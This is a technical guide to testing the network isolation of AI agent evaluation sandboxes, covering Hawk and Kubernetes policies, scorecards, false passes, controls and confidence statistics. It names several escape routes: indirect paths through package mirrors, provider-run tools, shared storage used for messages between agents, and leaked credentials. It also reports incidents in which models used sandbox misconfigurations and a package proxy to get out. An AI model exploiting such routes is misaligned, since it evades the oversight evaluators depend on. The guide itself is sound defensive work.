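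People used to Docker may be surprised that when a Hawk task's configuration gives one container internet access, every container in that sandbox gets it, except any whose networking is explicitly off. For example, if an evaluator gives the task container access so it can download an update, the agent container will be online too. On a platform that grants access to each container separately, the agent container would stay offline, and a tester who probed only from there would miss the task container's internet access.

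Hawk keeps samples apart by limiting what each sandbox may send. METR cautions that Hawk enforces this only on the sending side, and that evaluators shouldn't assume anything else isolates workloads in the cluster. Even if a test shows that two sandboxes can't connect to each other, another pod, such as a monitoring service, might still be able to connect to one of them.

The rule for named hosts allows only the exact names listed, and only on ports 80 and 443. Allowing hf.co, for example, doesn't allow the longer-named hosts that serve Hugging Face downloads. When Hawk's own proxy carries the traffic, it also blocks connections to allowed names that resolve to private addresses. A tester can check this by allowing a name they control and pointing it at the test server in the database's subnet.

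The test should also use the kind of sandbox that agents use, because Hawk usually opens an inbound port when a person attempts a task for comparison, but never for an agent. METR says that Hawk doesn't yet run an isolation probe of its own before a sensitive evaluation, and advises evaluators to read the generated network settings instead.

### What an allowlist entry opens

The test should report "reached" for an allowed destination, but the connection can still be harmful. METR warns that a list of permitted hosts doesn't stop an agent from sending data to one of them, for example by uploading it to a package index. For most named hosts, Hawk's proxy reduces this risk by accepting only the types of request that normally fetch data, with at most one byte of content. An agent can still put information in a request's web address or headers.

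The permitted service may also contact other systems. An indirect path is a route to a forbidden destination through a service that the sandbox is allowed to contact. In the worst case, the sandbox's reach is:

```
services on the allowlist
  + everything those services can contact
  + everything those destinations can contact in turn
```

In the fictional deployment, the package mirror needs internet access to fetch packages, and it shares a private network with the results database. If nothing stops the mirror from connecting to 10.20.4.15, both the internet and the database are within the sandbox's worst-case reach, even though a direct probe of either correctly reports "blocked". METR similarly writes of Hawk that whatever a host in a permitted address range relays is "in reach with it", and gives the examples of a DNS server and a load balancer that many websites share.

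Whether an agent can use such a path depends on the service in the middle. A mirror that fetches only named packages from fixed registries is of little use to the agent, while one that fetches any address on request, or has a flaw that makes it do so, is much more useful. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) reports the software company GitLab's view that allowlists are not trust boundaries. Permitted package registries, source-code systems and internal services become part of what an agent can attack. OpenAI (2026) reported such a case, in which models used their sandbox's package proxy as a way out.

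No list of direct probes from the sandbox can rule out every indirect path, because the tester would have to anticipate each flaw in the permitted service. Probing from the mirror itself is more practical. Using the mirror as a third starting point adds at most 48 checks to the original matrix, and fewer if the tester skips pointless ones such as the mirror contacting itself. The results give an upper limit on what an agent could reach by taking over the mirror. They also point to a fix, which is to let the mirror contact only the package registries it needs. An agent that controls the mirror then has no direct connection from there to the database holding the scores.

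### Routes that a probe inside the container cannot see

Some routes never pass through the sandbox's network, so the evaluator has to check them from outside.

**Tools on the model provider's servers.** The sandbox's network rules don't govern provider-run tools, such as the built-in web search and hosted code execution in UK AISI's *Standard Tools*, because the runner sends requests for them to the provider. An ordinary model request can also open a route if it refers to an image by its web address, because the provider may fetch that address itself.

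METR describes an optional restriction under which Hawk's model gateway rejects requests that use the provider's web search, give the provider's code-execution tool network access, or refer to an image or file by address. It works only for evaluation sets at the strict level that use restricted credentials. All tasks in a set share one gateway token, so marking a single task as strict doesn't restrict its provider-run tools. An evaluator can test the restriction by sending one request of each kind with the credentials that the evaluation will use and checking that the gateway rejects them all.

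**The runner's command channel.** Hawk's runner normally executes commands and transfers files through the Kubernetes API, which the sandbox's network policy doesn't affect. Even a container with networking turned off exchanges data with the runner this way. In the fictional deployment, the runner receives the agent's output through this channel and, by design, saves it to the production results database as part of the transcript. Safety depends on the runner treating that text as data and never as instructions, and a network probe can't check whether it does.

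The boundary also fails if the agent's commands run outside the sandbox. Inspect has a "local" option that runs them without a container. Hawk doesn't allow this option because the commands would have access to the runner's credentials and files. Task code still runs in the runner, and METR acknowledges that a compromised runner with the right permissions could change the network policies. Code from outside authors therefore needs a separate review.

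**Shared storage.** Two containers that can write to the same disk volume can exchange files without connecting to each other. A shared network service can have the same effect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents at OpenAI that were supposed to work separately left each other messages in a package service. An agent can also use storage to affect programs outside the sandbox. InfoQ describes attacks on coding agents in which the agent stayed inside its permitted environment but changed files that trusted programs outside later used. The tester should list every place the sandbox can write to and find out who else reads it. Writing a random marker from one sandbox and looking for it from another will reveal some of these connections.

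A test has to cover credentials, because a password or cloud key found inside a container may work from any machine that can reach the service. The agent might pass it to a provider-run tool with internet access, or print it into a transcript that many people can read. All 96 checks could give the expected results while the key still worked. Testers should therefore search the container's files and environment variables for secrets and find out where each one works.

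Hawk's proxy can keep some credentials out of the sandbox by adding them to approved requests after the requests leave it. A website that repeats a request's headers in its reply would still expose the credential to the agent, so METR tells evaluators to name the exact web paths that may receive it.

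## How are the results turned into a scorecard?

A full run of the coverage matrix gives the tester 96 results for the fictional deployment, plus the findings from outside the container. Whoever decides whether the evaluation can start uses a scorecard, a table of the isolation requirements, the probes for each one, the results and an overall verdict.

### What a row has to record

A row is useful if someone who wasn't there can tell what the tester tried, what happened and why the tester believes it. Nine fields are enough:

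| Field | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What the sandbox must or must not allow | The agent cannot reach scores or reference answers |
| Source | Where the probe starts | Agent container |
| Destination | Address, port and protocol | 10.20.4.15, TCP 5432 |
| Expected result | Open or closed | Closed |
| Observed result | Reached, blocked or inconclusive | Blocked |
| Evidence | The logs or recordings behind the observed result | Network plugin's log entry for the dropped probe |
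| Time | When the probe ran | 2 December 2026, 10:05 |
| Configuration version | The exact policies and container settings in force | Version 41 |
| Verdict | Pass, fail or inconclusive | Pass |

The tester should fill in the expected result before the run. Otherwise, a tester who finds an unexpected connection can easily decide that the sandbox was meant to have it all along.

The scorecard needs separate fields for the observed result and the verdict because the same result can be a pass or a fail, depending on the target. "Blocked" is a pass for the database but a fail for the package mirror, which the agent needs.

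Security auditors have used a similar format for years. *Specification for the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) Version 1.2* (Waltermire, Schmidt and colleagues, 2012), published by the US standards agency NIST, defines a file format for security checklists and their results. The format has a record for each rule and another for the whole run, which includes the target's address, the start and end times, and whether the test had administrator privileges. Privileges matter for a sandbox too, because an agent with administrator privileges in its container may be able to send kinds of packets that an ordinary user can't.

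NIST points out that results are meaningful only relative to the rules that produced them. A scorecard should therefore name the versions of both the test and the sandbox's configuration.

A trusted program outside the sandbox should write the scorecard. *sandbox-probe*, by the security consultancy ControlPlane, describes a tool that runs inside a sandbox and reports what it can access. To test a coding agent's built-in sandbox, the user asks the agent to run the tool. ControlPlane says the tool doesn't yet guard against an agent that intercepts and rewrites its output. That limit is reasonable for a quick check on a laptop, but an evaluator testing an untrusted agent needs results that the agent can't edit.

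### Twelve rows for the fictional deployment

The scorecard below covers a selection of the checks, and all twelve rows come from one run on 2 December 2026 against configuration version 41. "Drop logged" means that the network plugin logged the policy dropping the probe, and that the same kind of probe worked on an open path.

| # | Requirement | From | To | Expected | Observed | Evidence | Time | Verdict |
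|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent can work on its task | Agent container | Task container, TCP 80 | Open | Reached | Fresh token returned | 10:02 | Pass |
| 2 | Agent can install packages | Agent container | Package mirror, TCP 443 | Open | Reached | Probe's identifier in mirror's log | 10:03 | Pass |
| 3 | Task server can install packages | Task container | Package mirror, TCP 443 | Open | Reached | Probe's identifier in mirror's log | 10:04 | Pass |
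| 4 | Scores and answers are out of reach | Agent container | Results database, TCP 5432 | Closed | Blocked | Drop logged | 10:05 | Pass |
| 5 | Scores and answers are out of reach | Task container | Results database, TCP 5432 | Closed | Blocked | Drop logged | 10:06 | Pass |
| 6 | The database's neighbours are out of reach | Agent container | Test server in the same subnet, TCP 5432 | Closed | Blocked | Drop logged | 10:07 | Pass |
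| 7 | No access to cloud credentials | Agent container | Metadata address, TCP 80 | Closed | Blocked | Drop logged | 10:08 | Pass |
| 8 | No access to cloud credentials | Task container | Metadata address, TCP 80 | Closed | Inconclusive | Timed out; no log entry | 10:09 | Inconclusive |
| 9 | No internet access | Agent container | Public test server, TCP 443 | Closed | Blocked | Drop logged | 10:10 | Pass |
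| 10 | No internet access | Task container | Public test server, TCP 443 | Closed | Blocked | Drop logged | 10:11 | Pass |
| 11 | No access to the cluster's controls | Agent container | Kubernetes API, TCP 443 | Closed | Blocked | Drop logged | 10:12 | Pass |
| 12 | Samples are separate | Agent container | Test server in a second sandbox | Closed | Blocked | Drop logged | 10:13 | Pass |

The connection attempts in rows 1 to 3 have to succeed. Without this requirement, a careless tester could give a perfect score to a sandbox whose network had failed altogether.

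The result in row 8 is ambiguous. The probe timed out, which looks like a block, but the plugin has no record of dropping anything. One possible explanation is that no policy covers this path and only the metadata service's hop limit stopped the reply. The tester can check this by sending the same request from a pod on the same machine that has no egress policy. If that request also times out, the timeout in row 8 is not evidence that a policy is working.

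The overall verdict is "incomplete" until the tester settles row 8. No row has failed, but the evaluator can't yet claim that the sandbox meets its requirements.

### Gates, weights and averages

There are three common ways to combine rows into one result:

```
gate:            pass only if every critical row passed
pass rate:       rows passed / rows counted
weighted score:  weight of rows passed / weight of rows counted
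```

A critical row is one whose failure alone should stop the evaluation. In the fictional deployment, critical rows include every row for the results database, the metadata address and the internet. The row for pinging the package mirror isn't critical, since the agent is allowed to contact the mirror anyway.

If a colleague opens port 5432 on the results database to the agent container while fixing a bug and forgets to close it, the agent can connect to the database that holds its own scores. The other 95 checks in the matrix still pass, so the pass rate is 95/96, or 99%. Most readers would consider that excellent, but the 95 passes don't make up for the one failure, because an agent needs only one open path.

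Even with weighted checks, the score can stay high when the database port is open. In the matrix, 72 of the 96 checks concern destinations that should be closed. If each of those has a weight of 10 and the other 24 have a weight of 1, the total is 744. The open database port loses 10 points, so the score is 734/744, or 98.7%. Giving the database check alone a weight of 11, and every other check a weight of 1, would bring the score just below 90%. But somebody would then ask about the metadata address and the internet, and raising their weights too would dilute the database check again.

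Weighted scores are also hard to read. A user of OpenSCAP, a program that runs XCCDF checklists, complained that the numbers in a report didn't add up (Preisler, 2017, *OpenSCAP Evaluation Report summary*). The report listed 112 rules passed, 103 failed and 10 others. Preisler explained that the score was a weighted average in which severe rules counted for more.

XCCDF defines four scoring models, including a weighted average and an "absolute" model that gives 1 if every applicable rule passes and 0 otherwise. In NIST's sample report, the same run scores 67.5 on the default weighted model and 0 on the absolute one. The absolute score is more useful for deciding whether to start an evaluation.

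Payment-card security rules require scans that either pass or fail. Praetorian's *PCI ASV CVSS Scoring Engine and Pass/Fail Gate* describes how the company's product applies the pass/fail rule. A finding fails if its severity is 4.0 or more on a ten-point scale, or if it belongs to one of nine classes of flaw that fail automatically. One failing finding fails the whole scan. The severity threshold determines which findings can fail the scan, as a list of critical rows does for a scorecard, and an evaluator should likewise write that list before seeing the results.

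A pass rate is still useful for tracking regressions. If the evaluator runs the same 96 checks after every change, a fall from 96 passes to 93 is a reason to look for what broke. A rise in inconclusive results may mean that a log has stopped recording. The evaluator should compare individual rows as well as totals, because the total stays the same if one path is closed and another opens. The set of checks also has to stay the same for totals to be comparable. NIST similarly notes that its unnormalised "flat" score may not be comparable between systems because the maximum can vary.

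### Inconclusive and skipped rows

The gate needs a rule for rows without a clear result:

```
if any critical row failed:
    verdict = FAIL
else if any critical row was inconclusive or did not run:
    verdict = INCOMPLETE
else:
    verdict = PASS
```

One inconclusive timeout is enough to hold up an evaluation, even though most timeouts in a well-run sandbox are probably blocks, because the mistakes that open a path can also make its row inconclusive. If somebody forgot to apply a policy to the task container, for example, the plugin would drop nothing and log nothing. If the destination's reply then went missing for some other reason, the tester would see the same result as in row 8. Counting such rows as passes would hide the failures that the test is supposed to find.

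Test designers in other fields have reached similar conclusions. *LibCommon_VerdictControl*, part of a shared library for writing tests from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, sets the verdict to inconclusive after a timeout. In payment-card scanning, a firewall that blocks the scanner can make a server look safer than it is. *PCI DSS Compliance : Scan Interference* (2018), a warning from the security company Tenable, covers scans in which previously open ports appear closed or filtered, and describes the resulting report as "insufficient to certify this server".

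XCCDF keeps unclear results in the denominator, which can confuse people. In Lukasik (2014), *bug in html report*, a user suspected a bug because the report showed 192 passes, no failures and no errors, but a score of 96.79%. Lukasik explained that two other rules had returned "unknown", which the default model counts as not compliant. A simple pass rate would have been 192/194, or 99.0%. The score was probably lower because the default model averages within groups of rules first, so an unclear result in a small group lowers the score more. Leaving out the two unknown results would have given a score of 100%, which would have been more misleading.

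Skipped rows are more dangerous because they can be left out of the score. XCCDF excludes rules that the tool didn't check, or that don't apply, from the denominator. The fictional scorecard has 11 passes in 12 rows, or 92%. If the tester relabels row 8 as "not checked", the score rises to 11/11, or 100%, without any new evidence about the metadata address.

Even the absolute model has this weakness. It compares points earned with points available, and an unchecked rule adds nothing to either, so the relabelled scorecard would get a perfect 1. Read literally, the formula would also give 1 to a run that checked nothing, because both totals would be zero.

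Some omissions are legitimate, such as the 48 IPv6 checks on a cluster that has no IPv6. If the cluster has IPv6 but the probing tool doesn't support it, those 48 checks count as missing coverage. ControlPlane warns that its tool's fast option, which skips some large directories, could compromise the report by missing sockets (connection points for local programs) inside them. A scorecard from such a run should list what the tool skipped.

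Reporting the counts separately avoids most of this trouble. Qualys' *Tell me about the SCAP Scorecard Report* describes a compliance report that counts a host with unevaluated rules as active but includes it in neither the compliant nor the non-compliant total. For the fictional deployment, the summary line would be "12 planned, 11 passed, 0 failed, 1 inconclusive, 0 not run".

### Who decides that an attempt was blocked

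Published scorecards differ in how much evidence it takes for something to count as blocked. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) has 51 tests for environments that run code written by language models. Nineteen check whether code can get information about the system and its files, 17 cover changes to the file system, and eight cover external communication, such as a web request or a remote login. The other seven cover dangerous operations, such as filling the disk or shutting the machine down.

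The researchers ran the suite on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff runs untrusted code on Kubernetes with a hardened runtime and a network policy that blocks nearly all traffic. The result of each test was "Accessed", "Denied" or "Unknown".

All eight external-communication tests and all seven dangerous operations were "Denied" on Dyff. The eight communication tests all succeeded on a research laptop, which served as a positive control.

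The suite has no overall score, and a simple one would be misleading. Seven of the ten tests for system information returned "Accessed". Most of these results were harmless, such as reading the time zone, which many programs need. But the environment variables included keys and internal addresses, so the team reviewed whether the container needed them. A pass rate of three in ten would have counted access to the time zone and access to the keys equally. Listing the expected result beside each test would have made the keys stand out.

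The definition of "Denied" is too broad, because it covers not only permission errors but any test that "did not return the expected outcome". A mistyped address or a crashed script could therefore count as "Denied". The laptop run makes a broken script less likely, but it can't rule out a fault that occurs only on Dyff, such as a missing software library. An isolation scorecard should record such failures as inconclusive.

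Re-running inconclusive probes can change the final score. *Sandbox Breakout Probe Report*, by a developer who publishes as gilesknap (2026), describes a June 2026 test of a sandbox for the coding agent Claude, in which 20 AI agents each ran ten probes in one category. On the first pass, the agents classed 176 of the 200 probes (88%) as blocked and 24 as inconclusive. Other agents re-ran those 24 and changed every one to "blocked", which made the headline result 200 of 200 blocked.

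gilesknap's second run, on the same day, set the agents to a higher level of reasoning effort. This time the first pass flagged two escapes as well as 24 inconclusive probes. Verifying agents changed all 26 to "blocked", and the headline was again 200 of 200.

Re-examining doubtful results is good practice. For each result that changed, the report gives the first classification, the evidence and the verifier's reasons. XCCDF requires a similar record when an auditor overrides a result, with the old and new results, an explanation, the time and the name of the person who authorised the change.

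The verifiers' rule is harder to defend. They marked a result "blocked" unless they could reproduce a breach. A real breach could therefore be marked "blocked" because the verifier's attempt was weaker or conditions had changed. The verifiers often ran further tests, so many of their changes may well be right. But the final total doesn't separate probes that a control demonstrably stopped from those that a verifier couldn't repeat. An isolation test should default to "inconclusive" when a verifier can't reproduce a breach.

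The summary table also shows only final results, so each of its 20 rows lists ten probes and ten blocks. Only one row covers network egress and movement to other machines. If all ten of its probes had escaped, the overall score would still have been 95%. Because the agents designed their own probes from a list of starting ideas, the two totals come from different sets of checks and wouldn't be much use for tracking regressions.

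### Tested rows and argued rows

The evidence for a row in the scorecard can come from a live attempt, a safer substitute or reasoning about the design. SandboxEval uses substitutes because some of its tests would cause damage if they succeeded. For file changes, Rabin and colleagues checked whether the program had permission to write to a file, without changing the file. They used other substitutes for external communication and dangerous operations. They acknowledge that these substitutes indicate risk but don't guarantee what the real operation would do.

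Some rows in Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* are based on reasoning alone. The page is a scorecard for a runtime that Edera sells, which gives each workload its own small virtual machine. Edera took 18 scenarios from SandboxEscapeBench, a set of container-escape exercises that UK AISI introduced in *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* It tested 14 of them on a live cluster and judged the other four from the product's architecture, because the flaws involved need a kernel version or a component that the product doesn't have.

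Edera reports 16 scenarios blocked, one mitigated and one exposed, under the headline "zero escapes". In the exposed scenario, an operator had given the workload access to the host's file system, and the testers could read and change files there. Edera treats this as the operator's mistake and limits the claim to a "properly configured deployment". That may be a fair account of the product, but the headline and the exposed row describe different configurations. Listing the configuration version in each row would make this clear.

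Edera has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the product that came out well. It also chose the set-up, ran the tests and decided what counted as an escape. To its credit, it published the exposed row and said how many scenarios it hadn't tested live. Buyers have few independent comparisons. Rashidi (2026) surveyed 39 papers in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark.

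The four rows that rest on argument may all be correct. If a product doesn't contain a component, nobody can exploit a flaw in that component. But an argument depends on what its writer believes about the system, and a live test can show that those beliefs are wrong. For example, a probe of the results database would expose the colleague's over-broad network policy even if the writer didn't know about it.

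Edera's totals combine both kinds of evidence. The exposed scenario was one of the 14 live tests, so either 12 or 13 of the 16 "blocked" verdicts came from live attempts, depending on how the company assessed the mitigated scenario. To spare readers this calculation, the evidence field can begin with "tested", "substitute" or "argued", and the summary can count each kind separately. An evaluator can then require a live test for every critical row and accept arguments only where a test would be impossible or unsafe.

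## How much confidence does a pass justify?

Even a live test can produce a false pass. If the probe of the results database never left the agent container, a poorly designed scorecard shows the same result as if the network policy had blocked it. The more often the test produces false passes, the less confidence a pass justifies.

### Where false passes come from

Container images often include only what the task needs, so they may lack the program that a probe script calls. If the script treats the resulting error as "blocked", every closed row passes even though the script never attempted a connection.

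A rotten green test is a software test that passes although at least one of its checks never ran. Martinez, Etien and colleagues (2019), in *RTj*, searched 67 popular Java projects and found 427 such tests in 26 of them. In one test, the check was inside a loop over a list that was always empty. A sandbox isolation script that reads its destinations from a file could pass in the same way if the file were empty.

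A wrong hostname has much the same effect. If the tester types result-db.internal instead of results-db.internal, the lookup fails and no packet goes to 10.20.4.15. Lookups can also fail when the name is right. The Agent Sandbox demonstration uses two sandboxes, only one of which has permission to contact GitHub. If somebody forgets to apply the policy that allows DNS, both fail to reach it. A tester who looked only at the sandbox without permission would think the GitHub rule had stopped it.

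The probe may also fail because the database is down, as in the earlier upgrade example, or paused, as some cloud databases are after a period of inactivity. The agent could then connect once the database is running again.

On a busy platform, a probe with a short timeout can fail before it gets a connection. Kubernetes' tutorial *Declare Network Policy* sets a one-second timeout for its probe, which is plenty between two pods in a quiet test cluster. On Hawk, a sandbox without a network card can hold 64 connections to its proxy and sibling containers at once. According to METR, the next connection waits up to ten seconds, so a one-second probe would time out while still in the queue.

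A probe can also run too early. Kubernetes may apply a new pod's restrictions before its permissions, which can leave the pod with no connectivity when it starts. If the colleague's over-broad policy allows access to the results database, a probe in the pod's first moments could still find the path closed, even though it would open a few seconds later.

Another common mistake is to probe from the wrong container. Testers often start a separate pod with network tools, but Kubernetes policies select pods by label, and the new pod may not have the agent's labels. The Kubernetes tutorial runs the same command in two pods made from the same image, and only the pod labelled "access=true" can reach the web server. Copying the agent's service account (the identity a pod uses to log in to the cluster) doesn't help in the Agent Sandbox demonstration, because Cilium ignores the account and matches pods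 by label. Testers can also probe from the wrong platform. METR notes that Hawk's block on the private subnet doesn't apply when someone runs an evaluation locally in Docker.

Finally, somebody may have written a policy that nothing enforces, because the cluster's network plugin doesn't support policies. Kubernetes lists Flannel as a plugin without this support. Virtuozzo's *Using network policies in Kubernetes* says that Flannel was the default on its commercial platform for Kubernetes versions 1.27 to 1.29, before the platform switched to Cilium. minikube's *Network Policy* says that the default plugin in minikube, a tool for running a small cluster on one machine, doesn't support policies either, though newer versions of that plugin may.

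A network policy that the cluster doesn't enforce produces a false pass only if there is a second mistake, because a working probe would otherwise reach the database. The tester might count the policy's existence as proof that access is blocked, or run the test on a cluster that enforces policies and the evaluation on one that doesn't. The database might also be down during the test, and the tester might attribute the failed connection to the policy.

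### Expected results that move with the fault

Even if a probe works perfectly, its result can be worthless if the tester takes the expected result from the system under test. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, studied this problem in an air traffic control simulator. One test checked that aircraft waiting to land flew a racetrack pattern whose width was within 6% of the expected value. A deliberate fault in a table of speeds made the pattern 24% too narrow, but the test still passed because it calculated the expected width with the simulator's own code, using the same wrong speed.

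Canedo then rewrote the test to take its expected width from published flight procedures, and the new version caught 8 more of 46 deliberate faults. This evidence comes from one system, and the same person wrote both the system and its tests, so the gain may be larger or smaller in other systems.

The mechanism carries over because people are tempted to generate a scorecard's "expected" column from the network policies in force. Once the colleague's policy opens 10.20.0.0/16, the generated value for the results database changes from "closed" to "open". The probe connects, the two columns match, and the row passes. The expected values have to come from the written requirements, because filling in the column before the run doesn't help if the values come from the policies.

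### Positive controls

Every "blocked" result needs a positive control, run with the same program and timeout at nearly the same time. But a control that connects from the agent container to the package mirror shows only that the program runs and that the container has a working network. It would succeed even if the tester had mistyped the database's name.

In the second kind of control, the tester runs the same probe of the database from a pod that should be able to connect, such as one with the runner's network access. If that fails too, the database may be down or the name may be wrong, so the sandbox's failure isn't evidence of isolation.

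Neither control catches everything, so as a third check, the tester opens the path in a test copy of the deployment and sees whether the scorecard turns red.

| Cause of the false pass | Control: same container, open destination | Control: same destination, permitted starting point | Path opened in a test copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe program missing | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Hostname wrong | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it if the copy uses the same name |
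| Database down | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it, since the copy has its own database |
| Timeout too short | Only if the open path is as slow | Only if that route is as slow | Only if the copy is as slow |
| Wrong container | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if only the agent's container gains access |
| Policy not enforced | Misses it | Only by exposing whatever else stopped the probe | Catches it if the copy has the same plugin |

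Timing can also make a control misleading. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a new pod may reach one permitted pod immediately and another only a few seconds later, so a successful control doesn't prove that every rule has taken effect. Repeating both the probe and the control after a short wait is an easy precaution.

### Breaking the sandbox on purpose

The test copy should have the same network plugin, policies and container images as the real deployment, but with a dummy database and no agent. The tester runs the scorecard to get a clean result, introduces one fault, and runs the scorecard again. Then the tester undoes the fault and checks that the clean result comes back.

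| Fault in the copy | What the scorecard should show |
|---|---|
| A second policy lets the agent container contact 10.20.0.0/16 | Fails for the database and for the test server in its subnet |
| The task container loses the label that its policy selects | Fails for that container's database and internet rows |
| The plugin stops enforcing policies | Fails for nearly every closed row |
| The agent's image loses the probe program | Inconclusive for every row that starts there |
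| The test server in the database's subnet is off | Inconclusive for that row |

The last two faults affect only the test. They are worth including because a scorecard that stays green without a working probe program will stay green whatever the policy does. The metadata rows may not turn red under any of these faults, because the metadata service's hop limit can stop a reply even when the path is open.

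Software engineers have a systematic version of this called mutation testing. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović and Ivanković, 2021) describes its use at Google. A tool makes small artificial faults in a program, called mutants, and runs the existing tests against each one. In one example, the mutant deletes a line that adds data to a buffer. The tests call the function but never check the buffer's contents, so they still pass, and the engineer learns that this check is missing.

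Choosing the faults by hand is risky. Canedo had checked each test against a hand-picked fault before the study, and points out that the person who picks the fault usually wrote the test and has the same blind spots. A program can instead generate faults by changing the policy files. Kubernetes policies only grant permissions, so deleting one permission from a policy can't open a path. Changes that can open one include deleting the only policy that selects a pod, widening an address range, adding a port, and removing an exception from a range.

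Many generated faults will be useless. Petrović and Ivanković found that most mutants at Google were unproductive, meaning that a test written to catch them wouldn't improve anything. In a network, a fault might permit traffic that another policy already permits. Such a fault has no effect, so the scorecard should stay the same.

The tester can estimate the detection rate from the remaining faults, which really do open a path. If the scorecard turns red for 18 of 20, the estimate is 90%, but with so few faults the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. The interval is also valid only if those 20 faults are a fair sample of the mistakes people make, and they probably aren't.

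### What a pass does to the odds

Calculating how likely the path is to be open after a pass requires the detection rate and two other numbers. One is the prior, the estimated chance before the test that the path is open. The other is the chance that a closed path passes, which is below 100% because tests sometimes raise false alarms.

Suppose the prior is 5%, and a closed path passes 98% of the time. With a test that detects 90% of open paths:

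```
P(open after a pass)
  = P(open) × P(pass if open)
    / [P(open) × P(pass if open) + P(closed) × P(pass if closed)]
  = 0.05 × 0.10 / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.98)
  = 0.005 / 0.936
  = about 0.5%
```

If 50 out of 1,000 sandboxes have an open path to the production database, the test catches 45 of them and passes the other five. It also passes 931 of the 950 sandboxes that have no open path. So 936 sandboxes pass, and five of those have an open path.

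| Open paths the test detects | Open sandboxes that pass | Closed sandboxes that pass | Chance of an open path after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 50 | 931 of 950 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 25 of 50 | 931 of 950 | 2.6% |
| None; it always passes | 50 of 50 | 950 of 950 | 5% |

Passing the test in the bottom row doesn't change the estimated chance of an open path. A script that has no probe program and reads every error as "blocked" is a test of this kind, however long its scorecard is. If the detection rate were 68%, the lower end of the interval above, the chance of an open path after a pass would be about 1.7%, roughly three times the chance at a 90% detection rate.

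A second test helps only if it fails for different reasons than the first. If two independent tests each detect 90% of working connections and both pass, the chance that the sandbox can reach the production database falls from 0.5% after the first pass to about 0.05% after the second. Running the same script again with the same mistyped hostname leaves the chance at 0.5%, because the second run misses whatever the first one missed.

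The prior is the least certain number here. With a prior of 20%, a pass on the same 90% test leaves about a 2.5% chance of an open path, and with a prior of 1% it leaves about 0.1%. An evaluator can estimate the prior from past checks by counting how many sandbox configurations had an open path when examined closely. Zero would be a poor estimate. Anthropic says that neither it nor its evaluation partner knew about the misconfiguration behind the 2026 incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a review of the company's recent internal evaluations found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

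For a claim about the whole sandbox, the 5% prior and the detection rate should both describe the whole sandbox, not a single path. The fictional matrix has 72 checks of paths that should be closed. If each path independently had a 0.5% chance of being open after passing its check, the chance that at least one was open would be about 30%. That figure is almost certainly too high, because network faults cluster. A task container that no policy selects has dozens of open paths at once, and one working probe is enough to reveal the problem.

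### Two hundred passes in a row

An evaluator may want to rely on a long record without failures instead of guessing at priors. The rule of three is a standard formula for this. If an event hasn't happened in n independent trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. After 200 trials with no failure, that is 3/200, or 1.5%.

The 3/n rule approximates the highest failure rate p at which a clean record of n trials is still plausible. The chance of 200 clean trials is (1 − p)^200, which equals 5% when p is 1.49%. The rule gives 1.5%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They give the rule for more than 30 patients. At exactly 30, it gives 10% and the full calculation gives 9.5%.

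Repeated trials in isolation testing are usually not independent. Each operation in a surgeon's series involves a different patient, but a network policy is a fixed rule. If it drops one packet to 10.20.4.15 on port 5432, it will normally drop the next 199 identical ones. Those 200 results are close to a single observation, and with one trial the same calculation gives an upper limit of 95%, which is too high to be useful.

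Even when a test varies its inputs, more runs eventually find little new. Canedo cites a study by Ravi and Coblenz of 40 Python projects, in which tests that try many generated inputs made 96% of their discoveries within the first 350 inputs.

The rule works when the trials vary the conditions that could affect the result. To measure how often a pod starts before its policy takes effect, a tester could start 200 fresh sandboxes, spread over different machines and times of day, and probe the database from each one in its first second. If none connects, and the controls work, it's reasonable to say that at most about 1.5% of launches under those conditions allow a connection in that first second.

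An upper limit of 1.5% on the failure rate may still be too high. Anthropic's first review of the 2026 incidents covered 141,006 evaluation runs, and 1.5% of that is about 2,100 runs. To lower the limit below one failure in 141,006 launches, the tester would need more than 420,000 trials without a failure.

Adding upper limits together also gives too pessimistic a total. Suppose nine closed rows each have 200 clean, independent trials. Their individual limits of 1.5% add up to 13.5%, but a joint calculation puts the limit for the sum of all nine rates at about 1.5%, because it is very unlikely that every rate is at its own upper limit. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because combining its results compounds the pessimism.

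The rule doesn't remove the need for a prior either. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people should use what they already know when no failures have been observed, partly because supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting results. After 200 clean trials, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely gives an average estimate of 0.50%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 0.25%. For a sandbox, the network plugin's record and the number of people who can edit the policies are better guides than either prior.

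There is a worse problem when an agent is looking for the opening. The rule describes future trials drawn in the same way as past ones, and an adversary doesn't choose routes at random. Suppose one of a server's 65,535 TCP ports is open by mistake. A tester who tries 200 ports at random has a 0.3% chance of finding it. The rule then says that at most 1.5% of the ports are open, which is true, but an agent that tries them all will find the open one. (Adaptive search has its own section later.)

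### Dijkstra's objection

Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Each multiplication took only tens of microseconds, but trying all 2^54 possible pairs would have taken more than 10,000 years. Any practical test covers a negligible fraction of the possible inputs and may miss whole classes of critical cases.

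Testing every address and port from a sandbox is impractical. IPv4 has about 4.3 billion addresses, each with 65,535 TCP ports. At a thousand probes a second, trying every combination once would take almost 9,000 years, and the configuration would have changed long before the test finished.

The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a test does settle the inputs it covers, and that a tester can try every input when the set is small. For example, probing every TCP port on 10.20.4.15 would take less than two hours at ten probes a second. With good controls, the result would cover every direct TCP connection from one container to that address, for as long as nothing changed.

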